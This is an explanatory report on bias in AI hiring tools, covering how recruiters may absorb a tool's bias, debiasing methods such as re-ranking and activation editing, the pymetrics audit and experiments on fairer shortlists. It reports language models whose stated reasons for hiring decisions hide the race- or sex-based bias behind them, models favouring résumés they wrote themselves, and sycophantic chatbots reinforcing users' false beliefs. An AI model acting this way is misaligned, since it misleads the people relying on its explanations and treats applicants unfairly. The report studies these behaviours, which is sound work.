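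The bias also spread to new cases. After the advice stopped, participants saw a few samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which neither answer was right. In the second experiment of the 2023 study, people who had used the AI classified 58% of these samples in the direction of its error, while people who had worked alone did so for 43%. In hiring, the equivalent would be a borderline candidate whom the tool had never assessed.

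In the third experiment of 2023, 81% of participants reported that they had detected mistakes in the AI's advice, but noticing mistakes was not enough to keep people from repeating them. Some participants probably repeated the error often while many others rarely did, since the standard deviations were about as large as the averages or larger.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. Participants may have stopped looking closely at the samples and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a wrong rule from the AI. The ambiguous samples and the lack of a clear recovery in the third experiment favor the second explanation. The difference matters to employers because a recruiter's inattention might pass within a day, but a recruiter who learned a wrong rule could go on using it for years.

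The second phase followed directly after the first, and a whole session in the 2026 study took about 13 minutes, although Vicente and Matute write of an influence "in the long term". The later study strengthens the case that the effect is real, but the same two researchers ran it with almost the same task. They also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. This evidence comes from professionals, but from a single group and in medicine rather than hiring.

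### Beliefs about who does a job

A few experiments have studied beliefs closer to those a recruiter might use. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), people searched Google for either images or text describing occupations. Those who searched for images came to associate occupations more strongly with one gender than those who searched for text.

In a second experiment, from *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), some of the 459 participants searched for images of occupations and estimated the average age of people in each occupation. Others searched for unrelated things, such as apples, before making the same estimates. Compared with this control group, people who had picked an image of a woman guessed 1.75 years lower, and people who had picked an image of a man guessed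 0.64 years higher. Participants chose their own images, so their existing beliefs may explain part of this gap.

Guilbeault and colleagues also report an effect on hiring preferences, but the evidence is weaker. Control participants recommended hiring older people for occupations they associated with men. Because these participants had not searched for images of occupations, this correlation does not show that the images changed anyone's hiring preferences.

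In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) showed 782 people photos of strangers and asked them to choose character traits that fitted each one. When a simulated AI suggested traits that matched gender stereotypes, participants' choices became more stereotyped. Suggestions that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the original bias, though people took them up less readily. If lasting beliefs follow the same pattern, recruiters would learn a familiar bias from a tool more easily than they would unlearn it. This is a guess, because the researchers measured choices while the suggestions were still on the screen.

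### How a filtered sample creates a false belief

Recruiters also learn from the people who get through the process. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for engineering jobs, and 50 in each group would do well. A biased tool shortlists 40 of the capable men and 10 of the capable women, and the employer hires them all. A recruiter who sees these hires do well, and knows that equal numbers of men and women applied, may conclude that 40% of the men and 10% of the women were capable, wrongly treating everyone the tool rejected as unsuitable.

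A recruiter could avoid this error by comparing how well the hires from each group perform. All the hires do well in this example, so the comparison would give no reason to prefer men. We don't know how many recruiters make this comparison and how many rely on the number of successful women they can remember.

Comparing performance can also mislead if one group supplies few hires. Suppose that 60% of hires do well in the long run, among both men and women. The recruiter starts with the same impression of each group, as if two of four earlier hires had done well. The next two hires from each group happen to do badly, which lowers both estimates to two in six, or 33%. The tool then sends enough men for 20 more hires but no women. Twelve of those 20 hires do well, so the estimate for men rises to 14 in 26, or 54%, while the estimate for women stays at 33%.

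The recruiter in this example never turned down a woman. The recruiter's belief survives because the women who could have disproved it never got the job, a problem known as selective labels. If the employer installs an unbiased tool, the recruiter may still rate a woman below a man with the same CV, which is statistical discrimination based on a wrong group average. It would take ten more women, six of whom did well, to bring the recruiter's estimate of the share of women who do well back to 50%.

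*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) deals with a related problem in chatbots that tend to agree with the user. Such a chatbot samples examples according to how probable they would be if the user's existing belief were true, rather than how probable they actually are. A user who treats these examples as ordinary evidence will tend to become more certain of the belief even if it is false.

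The researchers tested this with a task in which people tried to discover the rule behind sets of numbers. An ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one told to confirm users' guesses, and people did worse with either than with random examples of the true rule. A hiring model trained on a recruiter's own choices could have a similar effect, because it recommends candidates similar to those the recruiter already prefers. The number task doesn't show how strong that effect would be in hiring.

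### From minutes to years

These experiments make it plausible that a recruiter can learn a bias from a tool, but they give little evidence of how large that bias would be after a year of work. It could be larger than in the laboratory, because recruiters may see thousands of recommendations, and participants' bias in the face and dot tasks grew with exposure. Hiring also has fewer clear right answers than counting cells, and feedback about a hire may take months to arrive.

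Other differences also suggest a smaller effect among recruiters. Participants had no experience with dots or invented diseases, whereas recruiters know their field and hear from colleagues and hiring managers. Recruiters also know that discrimination is illegal, and they may have to justify their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. The error rates of 18% and 33% in a tissue task therefore shouldn't be used as estimates for recruiters.

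Recruiters can also react in ways that laboratory tasks don't allow. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some recruiters said AI had made them less biased, but the researchers suspected it had made some more biased. Recruiters who felt overwhelmed by data regained a sense of control by relying on gut feeling and "culture fit", which can favor candidates who resemble current employees. This bias would come from resisting the tool rather than copying it. Interviews can't establish how common either change is, especially since people can misjudge how much a biased algorithm has influenced them, as they did in the dot experiment.

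A better study would test the same recruiters before they start using a tool, after months of use and again after the employer replaces it. Each time, they would assess matched fictional candidates without an algorithm's recommendation and estimate how many people in each group are qualified. Comparison recruiters would use a different tool or none. Allan and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically introduce a biased system into real decisions, but they could study employers that are already replacing one.

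The Jobindex records that Kaya and Bogers analyzed could give a first answer. If recruiters learn the recommender's bias, their own searches should become more like its recommendations as they gain experience with it. The overall figures don't show this, but they compare different jobs, and hidden names and photos make it harder for recruiters to act on a belief about women.

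## What can debiasing change in a model?

A hiring tool is easier to correct than a recruiter, who may keep a bias after the employer replaces the tool. Debiasing methods can alter the data, the training or the output. With language models, a developer can also change the prompt or the model's internal calculations.

### Changing the data or the training

In the earlier career-break example, recruiters contacted 30 of 100 applicants with a break and 50 of 100 without one, although the two groups were equally able. A developer could correct these records before training a model on them.

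*Relabeling* changes some recorded outcomes. Marking ten more applicants with a break as "contacted", and ten fewer of the others, gives both groups a rate of 40%.

*Reweighting* keeps the labels but gives some records more weight than others. Contacted applicants with a break make up 15% of the records. If contact were unrelated to career breaks, they would make up 50% × 40% = 20%, so each of them counts as 20/15, or 1.33 records. Each contacted applicant without a break counts as 20/25, or 0.8. When the applicants whom recruiters did not contact are weighted in the same way, both groups again have a contact rate of 40%.

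Both corrections are right only because the groups in the example are assumed to be equally able. A developer with real records has to decide how much of the gap comes from bias.

A third method changes the goal of training. A model normally learns by making its errors as small as possible. A *fairness constraint* limits the gap between groups, or adds a penalty for it, so that the model minimizes

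error + *λ* × gap between groups,

where *λ* sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one model is wrong about 20% of applicants and has a gap of 20 percentage points, while another is wrong about 22% and has a gap of 5 points. With *λ* = 0, training prefers the first. With *λ* = 0.2, the first scores 20 + 4 = 24 and the second 22 + 1 = 23, so training prefers the second.

These debiasing methods generally require the group membership of everyone in the training data. Employers may not want to share this information about their staff, as Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), an audit of the assessment company pymetrics.

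### Re-ranking ten candidates

Other methods adjust the model's output without changing the model. A *group-aware threshold* gives each group its own cutoff, such as 60 points for men and 55 for women. An employer that uses these cutoffs explicitly treats applicants differently by sex, which can create its own legal problems.

*Re-ranking* changes the order of a list. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe how LinkedIn did this in Recruiter, its product for finding candidates. Their simplest algorithm, Det-Greedy, starts with a target share *p* for each group. Among the first *k* candidates, a group should have at least *pk* places, rounded down, and at most *pk*, rounded up. The algorithm fills the list from the top:

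1. If a group would otherwise fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's best remaining candidate.
2. If no group is at risk, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.

Suppose six men and four women match a search, and the target is 40% women.

| Rank | Order by score alone | Women required in the list so far | Det-Greedy's choice | Reason |
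|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 96 | 0 or 1 | Man, 96 | Highest score |
| 2 | Man, 94 | 0 or 1 | Man, 94 | Highest score |
| 3 | Man, 92 | 1 or 2 | Woman, 88 | Minimum for women |
| 4 | Man, 90 | 1 or 2 | Man, 92 | Highest score |
| 5 | Woman, 88 | 2 | Woman, 84 | Minimum for women |
| 6 | Man, 86 | 2 or 3 | Man, 90 | Highest score |
| 7 | Woman, 84 | 2 or 3 | Man, 86 | Highest score |
| 8 | Woman, 82 | 3 or 4 | Woman, 82 | Minimum for women |
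| 9 | Man, 80 | 3 or 4 | Man, 80 | Highest score |
| 10 | Woman, 78 | 4 | Woman, 78 | Minimum for women |

The top five now include two women instead of one, and the average score of the top five drops from 92 to 90.8. The man with 90 points falls from fourth place to sixth. The order within each sex stays the same, so if the model has underrated the woman with 78 points compared with the other women, re-ranking doesn't correct that.

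The result also depends on the target, which LinkedIn set to the gender mix of everyone who matched the recruiter's search. Geyik and colleagues relate this to equal opportunity, but that connection holds only if everyone who matches the search counts as qualified. If a recruiter asks for ten years of experience in a field that long kept women out, the target share of women will be low.

In 2018 LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, half of whom saw re-ranked results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before, and candidates accepted about as many, so LinkedIn extended re-ranking to all Recruiter users. This is strong evidence that a company can correct the gender balance of its lists on a large scale. The test did not measure whether the re-ranked lists changed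 whom employers hired.

Det-Greedy always meets the minimums if there are at most three groups. With four or more, it can miss one because two groups may need the same place in the ranking to meet their minimums. An employer that wants to balance sex and race together may therefore need one of the more complicated algorithms that Geyik and colleagues describe.

### Why deleting sex and race leaves proxies

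Removing sex and race from a model's inputs leaves their proxies in place. Pymetrics scored applicants on how they played short online games, and its models used no demographic information or obvious proxies, such as zip codes. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues still found that men and women differed significantly on 19 or 30 of the 64 game features, depending on the statistical test.

Such differences may each be small, but several together can be strong evidence of a person's gender. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men play a game in a certain way. In a pool with equal numbers of each, the odds that someone who plays that way is a woman are 1.5 to 1. If a person has five unrelated features, each with the same 60/40 split, the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1.

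Hiding names has a similar limit with language models. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the salary gap between men and women where their effect was detectable. The wording of the résumé accounted for the rest.

A developer could also remove proxies for sex and race, but many of them, such as work experience, help predict performance. An employer that holds no data on sex or race can't check whether its model treats groups differently. Pymetrics kept this data out of the model's inputs but used it for testing.

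### Why the fairness criteria conflict

A developer who can measure the gap still has to decide what to equalize. One common requirement is *calibration*, which means a score has the same meaning in every group. If a model gives some men and some women an 80% chance of doing well, 80% of those men and 80% of those women should do well. Another is equal error rates, which means the model misses the same share of capable people in each group and wrongly selects the same share of unsuitable ones.

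In this invented example, the score is calibrated, and the employer shortlists everyone with a score of 80%.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80% | 50, of whom 40 would do well | 25, of whom 20 would do well |
| Score of 20% | 50, of whom 10 would do well | 75, of whom 15 would do well |
| **Capable applicants shortlisted** | **40 of 50 (80%)** | **20 of 35 (57%)** |
| **Unsuitable applicants shortlisted** | **10 of 50 (20%)** | **5 of 65 (8%)** |

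The employer misses 43% of the capable women but only 20% of the capable men. To shortlist 80% of the capable women, it needs to add eight more capable women. It can't tell which of the low-scoring women are capable, so it has to add about 40 of them to find eight. Only 28 of the 65 women on the shortlist (43%) would then do well, compared with 80% of the men, whereas the two rates were equal before.

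The conflict comes from the different *base rates*, the shares of each group who would do well, which are 50% and 35% here. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *t* the share of its capable members whom the tool shortlists, and *v* the share of its shortlisted members who would do well. The share of unsuitable members whom the tool shortlists is then

*b*/(1 − *b*) × *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

If *t* and *v* are the same for two groups but *b* differs, this share must differ too, unless the tool shortlists no unsuitable applicants. In 2016, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general version for scores, showing that calibration and equal error rates can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

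Better data can weaken the conflict if the difference in base rates comes from biased performance ratings. If the difference is real, the employer has to make a choice that no debiasing method can make.

A fairer model is not necessarily less accurate, even though fairness criteria conflict with each other. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares several language models with one built for hiring and concludes that a well-designed model can do well on both fairness and accuracy.

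### Telling a language model not to discriminate

An employer that rents a language model usually can't retrain it, but can add an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder about the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. They gave models real information technology résumés, with names that signaled race and sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate.

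With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero. The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as an employer might. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points, despite the same instructions. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Women also gained an advantage over men, though generally a smaller one.

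Karvonen and Marks found no prompt wording that reliably prevented this. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Meta's description contained phrases about diversity, which might have explained the direction of the bias, but deleting them made little difference.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of the explanations mentioned race or sex. A recruiter who read them would have seen only ordinary reasons for each decision.

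The researchers had more success when they changed the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts that signal different races, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction *u* in which the groups differ, scaled to a length of 1.
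3. Find the midpoint *m* between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a résumé, replace each activation *a* with *a* − (*a*·*u* − *m*)*u*, where *a*·*u* measures how far *a* lies in the direction *u*.

If texts about Black people average 3 in this direction and texts about white people average 1, the researchers set every résumé to 2. They did the same for sex. Gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and were usually below 1. The method worked even when the only sign of race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black or mostly white college.

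The method lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The larger obstacle is that the user must be able to edit the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and Marks tried the method on four open models, but an employer that uses a commercial model through its developer's service generally can't apply it. Their prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and they tested only Black and white candidates and only men and women.

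Newer models may behave differently, but the 2026 results are inconclusive. Gao and colleagues found no clear racial or gender preference in GPT-5.4-mini, but they used a short prompt with no description of company culture and no instruction against bias. The setting can also push the bias in the opposite direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that, in tests of six open models, job advertisements with assertive, stereotypically male language lowered female candidates' scores. Warmer, more cooperative language partly reversed this effect.

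### A vendor that debiased its models before release

Pymetrics is the best-documented case of a vendor that tried to remove bias before employers used its models. According to Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, it built a separate model for each client's job in the following way:

1. The client selected 50 to 100 of its high-performing employees, who played the games.
2. Pymetrics drew a comparison group from its database of earlier players.
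3. A model learned to tell the two groups apart from their play.
4. Pymetrics searched for a combination of features that predicted well and produced small differences by sex and race.
5. It tested the model on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 players, with equal proportions from each sex and racial category.
6. It released the model only if the lowest group's selection rate was at least 0.8 times the highest group's, at two different cutoffs.

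Pymetrics therefore debiased its models by choosing features and rejecting models that failed a test. It did not relabel its data or re-rank applicants. The test came after training and was not part of the training objective.

The auditors examined pymetrics' code and one complete set of client data in the summer of 2020. They tried to get a biased model through by manipulating the employee data, but the code flagged every attempt. Staff could technically have released an untested model, but they had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second data scientist reviewed their work. The auditors concluded that the company did what it said it did. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) still presented the case as an example of accountable AI "done well".

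Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, and four of its employees are co-authors. The auditors kept the right to publish unfavorable results, but they agreed not to question the 0.8 rule. They did not check how the models performed after release, but they warned that the reference group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job.

### What happened after release

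Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records needed to check this. They cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics' models scored every application and, on average, did not recommend 41.8% of them. The researchers treat not being recommended as a likely rejection because employers received too many applications to review them all.

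The models look acceptable if one pools all the applications. They recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so every ratio is above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics reached the same conclusion in an earlier study. But US guidelines call for assessing each job separately, which Bommasani and colleagues did. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions.

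| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the white selection rate, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% (39,986) | 14.74% (115,317) |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

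Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, uses an example to show how pooling can hide such gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool recommends 80% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs, but 60% of white applicants for both. If each group splits its applications evenly between the two, the pooled rates are 55% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.92, while the ratio for finance jobs alone is 0.5.

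Models that had passed the test before release may have produced these results because applicants for a particular job differed from the reference group, a risk the auditors had warned about. Some models may also have deteriorated over time, or clients may have asked for changes to the standard process. The records do not show which explanation matters most. Pymetrics said that it retested released models every year and replaced those that failed, but the auditors did not examine this process.

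### The same person, rejected everywhere

A shared vendor can also cause a problem that no test of a single job would reveal. If five employers use tools that each shortlist half of the men and half of the women, every adverse impact ratio is 1. About 3% of people who apply to all five will be rejected everywhere if the five decisions are independent, but 50% will be if all five employers use the same model. Bommasani and colleagues call rejection by every employer *systemic rejection*.

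In the pymetrics data, 42 models assessed applicants for positions at more than one company, but few people were assessed by the same model at different employers. A more common reason for similar outcomes was that pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of failing, the figure would be about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, the rate was 4%, but this estimate is less certain because there were only 522 of them.

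The researchers also scored 939 applicants with 495 models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. But if people applied only to positions similar to those they had already chosen, they would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

Part of this pattern may reflect real differences in ability, since employers who decide independently can all reject a weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues found no excess of systemic rejection in a field experiment with 108 companies, which they see as a sign that shared algorithms are responsible for the pattern. But the applicants in that experiment were fictional, and its designers tried to make them equally appealing. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from that of differences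 between real applicants.

### Faults in the method, the audit and the data

A successful correction makes a model's output meet a chosen criterion for the people and cutoff that the developer tested. LinkedIn has achieved this in its lists, and it can matter a great deal when recruiters look only at the top.

A debiasing method that corrects for sex and race leaves in place biases that its criterion doesn't measure. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models prefer résumés they wrote themselves to equally good ones written by people. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist. A demographic audit would not test for this preference. Changing the prompt or combining the votes of several models reduced it by 17% to 63%.

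Other faults were in the audit, which pooled different jobs and ignored combinations of sex and race. Bommasani and colleagues compared these combinations and found that 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on Black men. These figures are higher partly because comparing more groups tends to raise the selection rate of the most-selected group.

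The data limit what a correction or an audit can establish. About 60% of the applicants had not reported their race, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 had, so they probably missed some cases of adverse impact. They also had no independent measure of ability, so they could show unequal selection rates but not how many capable people the models rejected. In Pymetrics' training data, each client decided which employees counted as high performers. If a client's managers had underrated some groups, a model could pass the 0.8 test and still learn from those ratings what a good employee looks like.

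## Do fairer recommendations lead to fairer hiring?

LinkedIn's re-ranking made 95% of its candidate searches representative, but the company did not measure who got the jobs. Correcting a model changes hiring only if the people who use it choose differently as a result. Researchers have tested whether they do in experiments with members of the public, students and hiring professionals.

### Opportunities and outcomes

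*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu and Saint-Jacques, 2022), written by two LinkedIn researchers, distinguishes opportunities from outcomes. An opportunity is something the algorithm fully controls, such as a place in a ranking or a notification about a job. An outcome depends on what people do next, including whether a job seeker applies and whether a recruiter responds.

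One of their examples is InstaJob, a LinkedIn algorithm that notifies members about newly posted jobs. For each member and job, the version they studied predicted a number *Y*:

- *Y* = 0 if the member does not apply after a notification
- *Y* = *α* if the member applies but gets no attention from the recruiter
- *Y* = 1 if the member applies and gets the recruiter's attention

LinkedIn keeps *α* secret, but it lies between 0 and 1. Members receive a notification if their predicted *Y* is above a threshold. Yu and Saint-Jacques call the algorithm biased if it underestimates *Y* for one group compared with another, because equally qualified people then get different opportunities.

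The researchers tested an old version of the algorithm by comparing men and women whose scores were just above the threshold. The men went on to have better outcomes, which meant that the algorithm had underestimated them. The researchers estimated that correcting the scores would have sent more notifications to men and fewer to women, and raised the total of *Y* by almost 1%.

Such a correction does not change how people behave. Women may not apply for jobs that equally qualified men would apply for, and recruiters may prefer one group's applications. Yu and Saint-Jacques therefore conclude that changing the algorithm alone cannot remove all bias from the platform.

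Their distinction is useful, but recruiter attention is part of what InstaJob learned to predict, so recruiters' bias can also affect the opportunities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *α* is 0.5 and that 40% of equally qualified men and women apply when they get a notification. Recruiters pay attention to 50% of the men's applications and 30% of the women's. The average *Y* is then

0.4 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 for men, and

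0.4 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.26 for women.

An algorithm that predicts both numbers correctly is unbiased by this definition, but with a threshold of 0.28 it notifies only the men. Yu and Saint-Jacques acknowledge that they judge the algorithm only against the objective LinkedIn gave it, and they leave the fairness of that objective to future work.

### Moving women up the list

*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested whether Det-Greedy, the re-ranking algorithm LinkedIn used, changes whom people choose. The study used three lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a website where people hire freelancers for everyday jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, and most of the women were in the bottom half.

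The researchers recruited 1,079 people in the United States to act as employers. Each participant ranked their top four of the ten candidates for each of three jobs (help with moving, event staffing and shopping). Some participants saw the candidates in TaskRabbit's order, some in a random order, and some in a re-ranked order that put the women second, fourth and sixth.

| Women's share of | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Re-ranked |
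|---|---|---|---|
| Moving: first choices | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving: all four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing: first choices | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing: all four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping: first choices | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping: all four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Women made up 30% of every list, so a share of 30% means equal selection rates. For moving jobs, re-ranking raised women's share of first choices from about 10% to almost 30%. Their share of all four choices rose by only 5 percentage points, because nearly all the gain was in first choices. Among second, third and fourth choices together, women's share rose from about 27.6% to 28.8%. Re-ranking would therefore make a large difference if an employer contacts only their first choice, but a much smaller one if they interview all four.

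A random order did almost as well as re-ranking for all four choices, which suggests that much of the benefit came from dropping TaskRabbit's order. But a random order loses information about which candidates fit the job, while re-ranking keeps the order within each sex.

To test whether participants had their own gender preferences, Sühr and colleagues also swapped the candidates' sexes. Some participants saw three men with the profiles and positions previously given to the three women. After re-ranking, the men received 30.9% of the choices for moving jobs and the women 28.5%. For event staffing, the men received 27.6% and the women 32.4%. These gaps are small, but they fit common stereotypes about the jobs, and re-ranking did not remove them.

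The effect also depended on the candidates' records. On one list, most of the men had completed far more jobs than the women, and re-ranking raised women's share of the choices for moving jobs only slightly, from 16.5% to 18.4%. On another, nobody had completed more than two jobs, and women's share rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. Participants had good reason to value experience, but the number of jobs a worker has completed also depends on whom earlier customers chose, so a re-ranked list still shows the next customer the results of past discrimination.

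Some participants tried to be fair on their own. The researchers read 100 of the longer written explanations, and about one in eight described a deliberate effort to choose men and women equally. Others admitted to favoring one sex for one job and making up for it in another. Choices for a single job can therefore be misleading about how a person treats men and women overall.

These results may understate what re-ranking can do in a real search. All ten candidates fitted on one screen, so participants could easily see the women at the bottom. A recruiter with hundreds of results may never get that far down the list. On the other hand, the researchers picked lists that ranked women low, so that re-ranking could make a difference. They also told participants that the algorithm used information from full résumés, which gave them a reason to follow its order.

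### Balanced shortlists

An employer can also change the number of women on a shortlist, as well as their positions. Peng and colleagues tested this in their experiment, in which participants ranked the best four of eight fictional candidates. For each of 14 occupations, 100 people saw a slate with two women, 100 saw one with four, and 100 saw one with six.

When a slate had four women and four men, participants showed no statistically significant preference for either gender in ten occupations. These included some that few women work in, such as plumbing, where participants chose women 50% of the time. In several occupations, including plumbing and software engineering, participants also chose women roughly in proportion to their numbers on the unbalanced slates. If recruiters behave this way, doubling the number of women on a shortlist doubles the number they choose.

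In the other four occupations, preferences persisted even when the slate was balanced. Women received 60% of the choices for OB-GYNs (doctors who specialize in pregnancy and women's health), 58% for nannies, 45% for dermatologists and 47% for urologists. The urology result is significant because six out of 100 participants chose only men, when one or two would be expected by chance.

Adding more male candidates did not remove the preference for female OB-GYNs and nannies. Some unbalanced slates also seemed to create a preference that was absent with balanced ones. For example, when women made up three-quarters of the slate, male participants chose fewer female dermatologists and urologists than expected. But the study covered 14 occupations, three kinds of slate, and both male and female participants, so a few such results could be due to chance.

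Participants said they thought a friend would feel more comfortable with a female OB-GYN. This resembles the customer preferences in Becker's theory of discrimination, and a shortlist doesn't change what patients want. In other occupations, male and female participants had opposite preferences that canceled out in the average, so a balanced slate could lead to different results depending on who reviews it.

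Peng and colleagues report that the preferences disappeared when they looked only at first choices. That conclusion is doubtful for OB-GYNs, because women made up 59% of first choices and 60% of all four choices. First choices were only a quarter of the data, so a real preference was harder to detect among them. The ten occupations without a significant preference may still involve bias, because an experiment with 100 participants per slate could easily miss a difference of three or four percentage points.

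### When the applicant turns down the advice

Job seekers also decide what to do with a recommendation. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a system that suggests college majors based on a person's Facebook likes. They trained it on data from 16,619 users and compared two versions.

The gender-aware version based its suggestions on the majors of other people of the same gender. The debiased version removed the difference between the average woman and the average man from its numerical description of each person, much as Karvonen and Marks later did inside language models. The gender-aware version suggested computer science only to men, while the debiased one suggested it to men and women about equally often. The debiased version was also better at predicting which majors people had chosen in past data.

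The researchers then gave three suggestions to each of 202 students at an American university. A suggestion scored 1 point if the student would consider it as a career, 0.5 if the student didn't know, and 0 otherwise. Suggestions from the debiased version averaged 0.279 and those from the gender-aware version averaged 0.372, so the students liked the fairer suggestions less.

Part of the reason may be that students avoided majors they associated with the other sex. The average score was 0.23 for those majors, 0.36 for majors they associated with their own sex, and 0.34 when they made no such association or did not identify as male or female. But most students rejected gender stereotypes when the researchers asked about them directly. Some may have hidden their real views, or worried about how others would treat them in a field dominated by the other sex.

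This is weak evidence about how people choose careers, since 82% of the students had already settled on a major and were unlikely to change it. The two versions also differed in more than gender, because the researchers removed the effect of each major's popularity from the debiased version. That version may therefore have suggested more unusual majors that appealed to fewer students of either sex. The study does show that a system can be more accurate and fairer on past data and still be less acceptable to its users.

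### Why advice that ignores sex can preserve a false belief

The most common way to make a recommendation look fair is to leave out sex and race. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows mathematically that this can backfire if the person who receives the advice has a false belief about group differences.

Suppose a recruiter has to estimate how well candidates from groups A and B will perform. The candidates are alike apart from their group. The model uses these quantities:

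- *D* is the true gap between the groups' average performance.
- *d* is the gap the recruiter believes in before getting any advice.
- *σ*² is the variance of individual performance around the group average.
- *τ*² is the variance of the recruiter's belief about each group's average, so a larger value means a less certain recruiter.
- *n* is the number of past employees in the data, half of them from each group.

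The recruiter then receives one of two kinds of advice.

*Advice that ignores group* is the average performance of all *n* past employees. If it is higher than the recruiter expected, Group A, Group B or both may be better than the recruiter thought, but the recruiter can't tell which from the average. A recruiter who is equally uncertain about both groups therefore raises both estimates by the same amount, and the believed gap stays at *d*.

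*Group-specific advice* is the average performance of the *n*/2 past employees from the candidate's own group. The recruiter combines this average with the earlier belief about the group, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable:

new estimate = (*σ*² × earlier belief + (*n*/2)*τ*² × average in the data) / (*σ*² + (*n*/2)*τ*²).

Subtracting the estimate for Group B from the estimate for Group A gives the new gap. On average, the gap in the data equals the true gap *D*, so the recruiter's expected gap becomes

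(*σ*²*d* + (*n*/2)*τ*²*D*) / (*σ*² + (*n*/2)*τ*²).

With *σ*² = 100, *τ*² = 25, *n* = 40, *d* = 10 and *D* = 2, the new gap is (100 × 10 + 20 × 25 × 2) / (100 + 20 × 25) = 2,000 / 600, or about 3.3. The table adds invented group averages and assumes the averages in the data match the true ones.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 75 | 73 | 2 |
| Recruiter's belief without advice | 75 | 65 | 10 |
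| After advice that ignores group (74 for everyone) | 78.3 | 68.3 | 10 |
| After group-specific advice (75 for A, 73 for B) | 75 | 71.7 | 3.3 |

The advice that ignores group makes the recruiter too optimistic about Group A and leaves Group B far behind. If the employer carried out the advice automatically, there would be no gap, because everyone would score 74, while group-specific scores would produce a gap of 2. An auditor who checked only the model would therefore prefer the version that leads to the larger gap once a recruiter is involved.

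With more data, the recruiter gets closer to the truth, and the believed gap falls to about 2.2 when *n* = 400. A stubborn recruiter learns much less. If *τ*² is 1 instead of 25 and *n* is 40, the gap falls only to 8.7.

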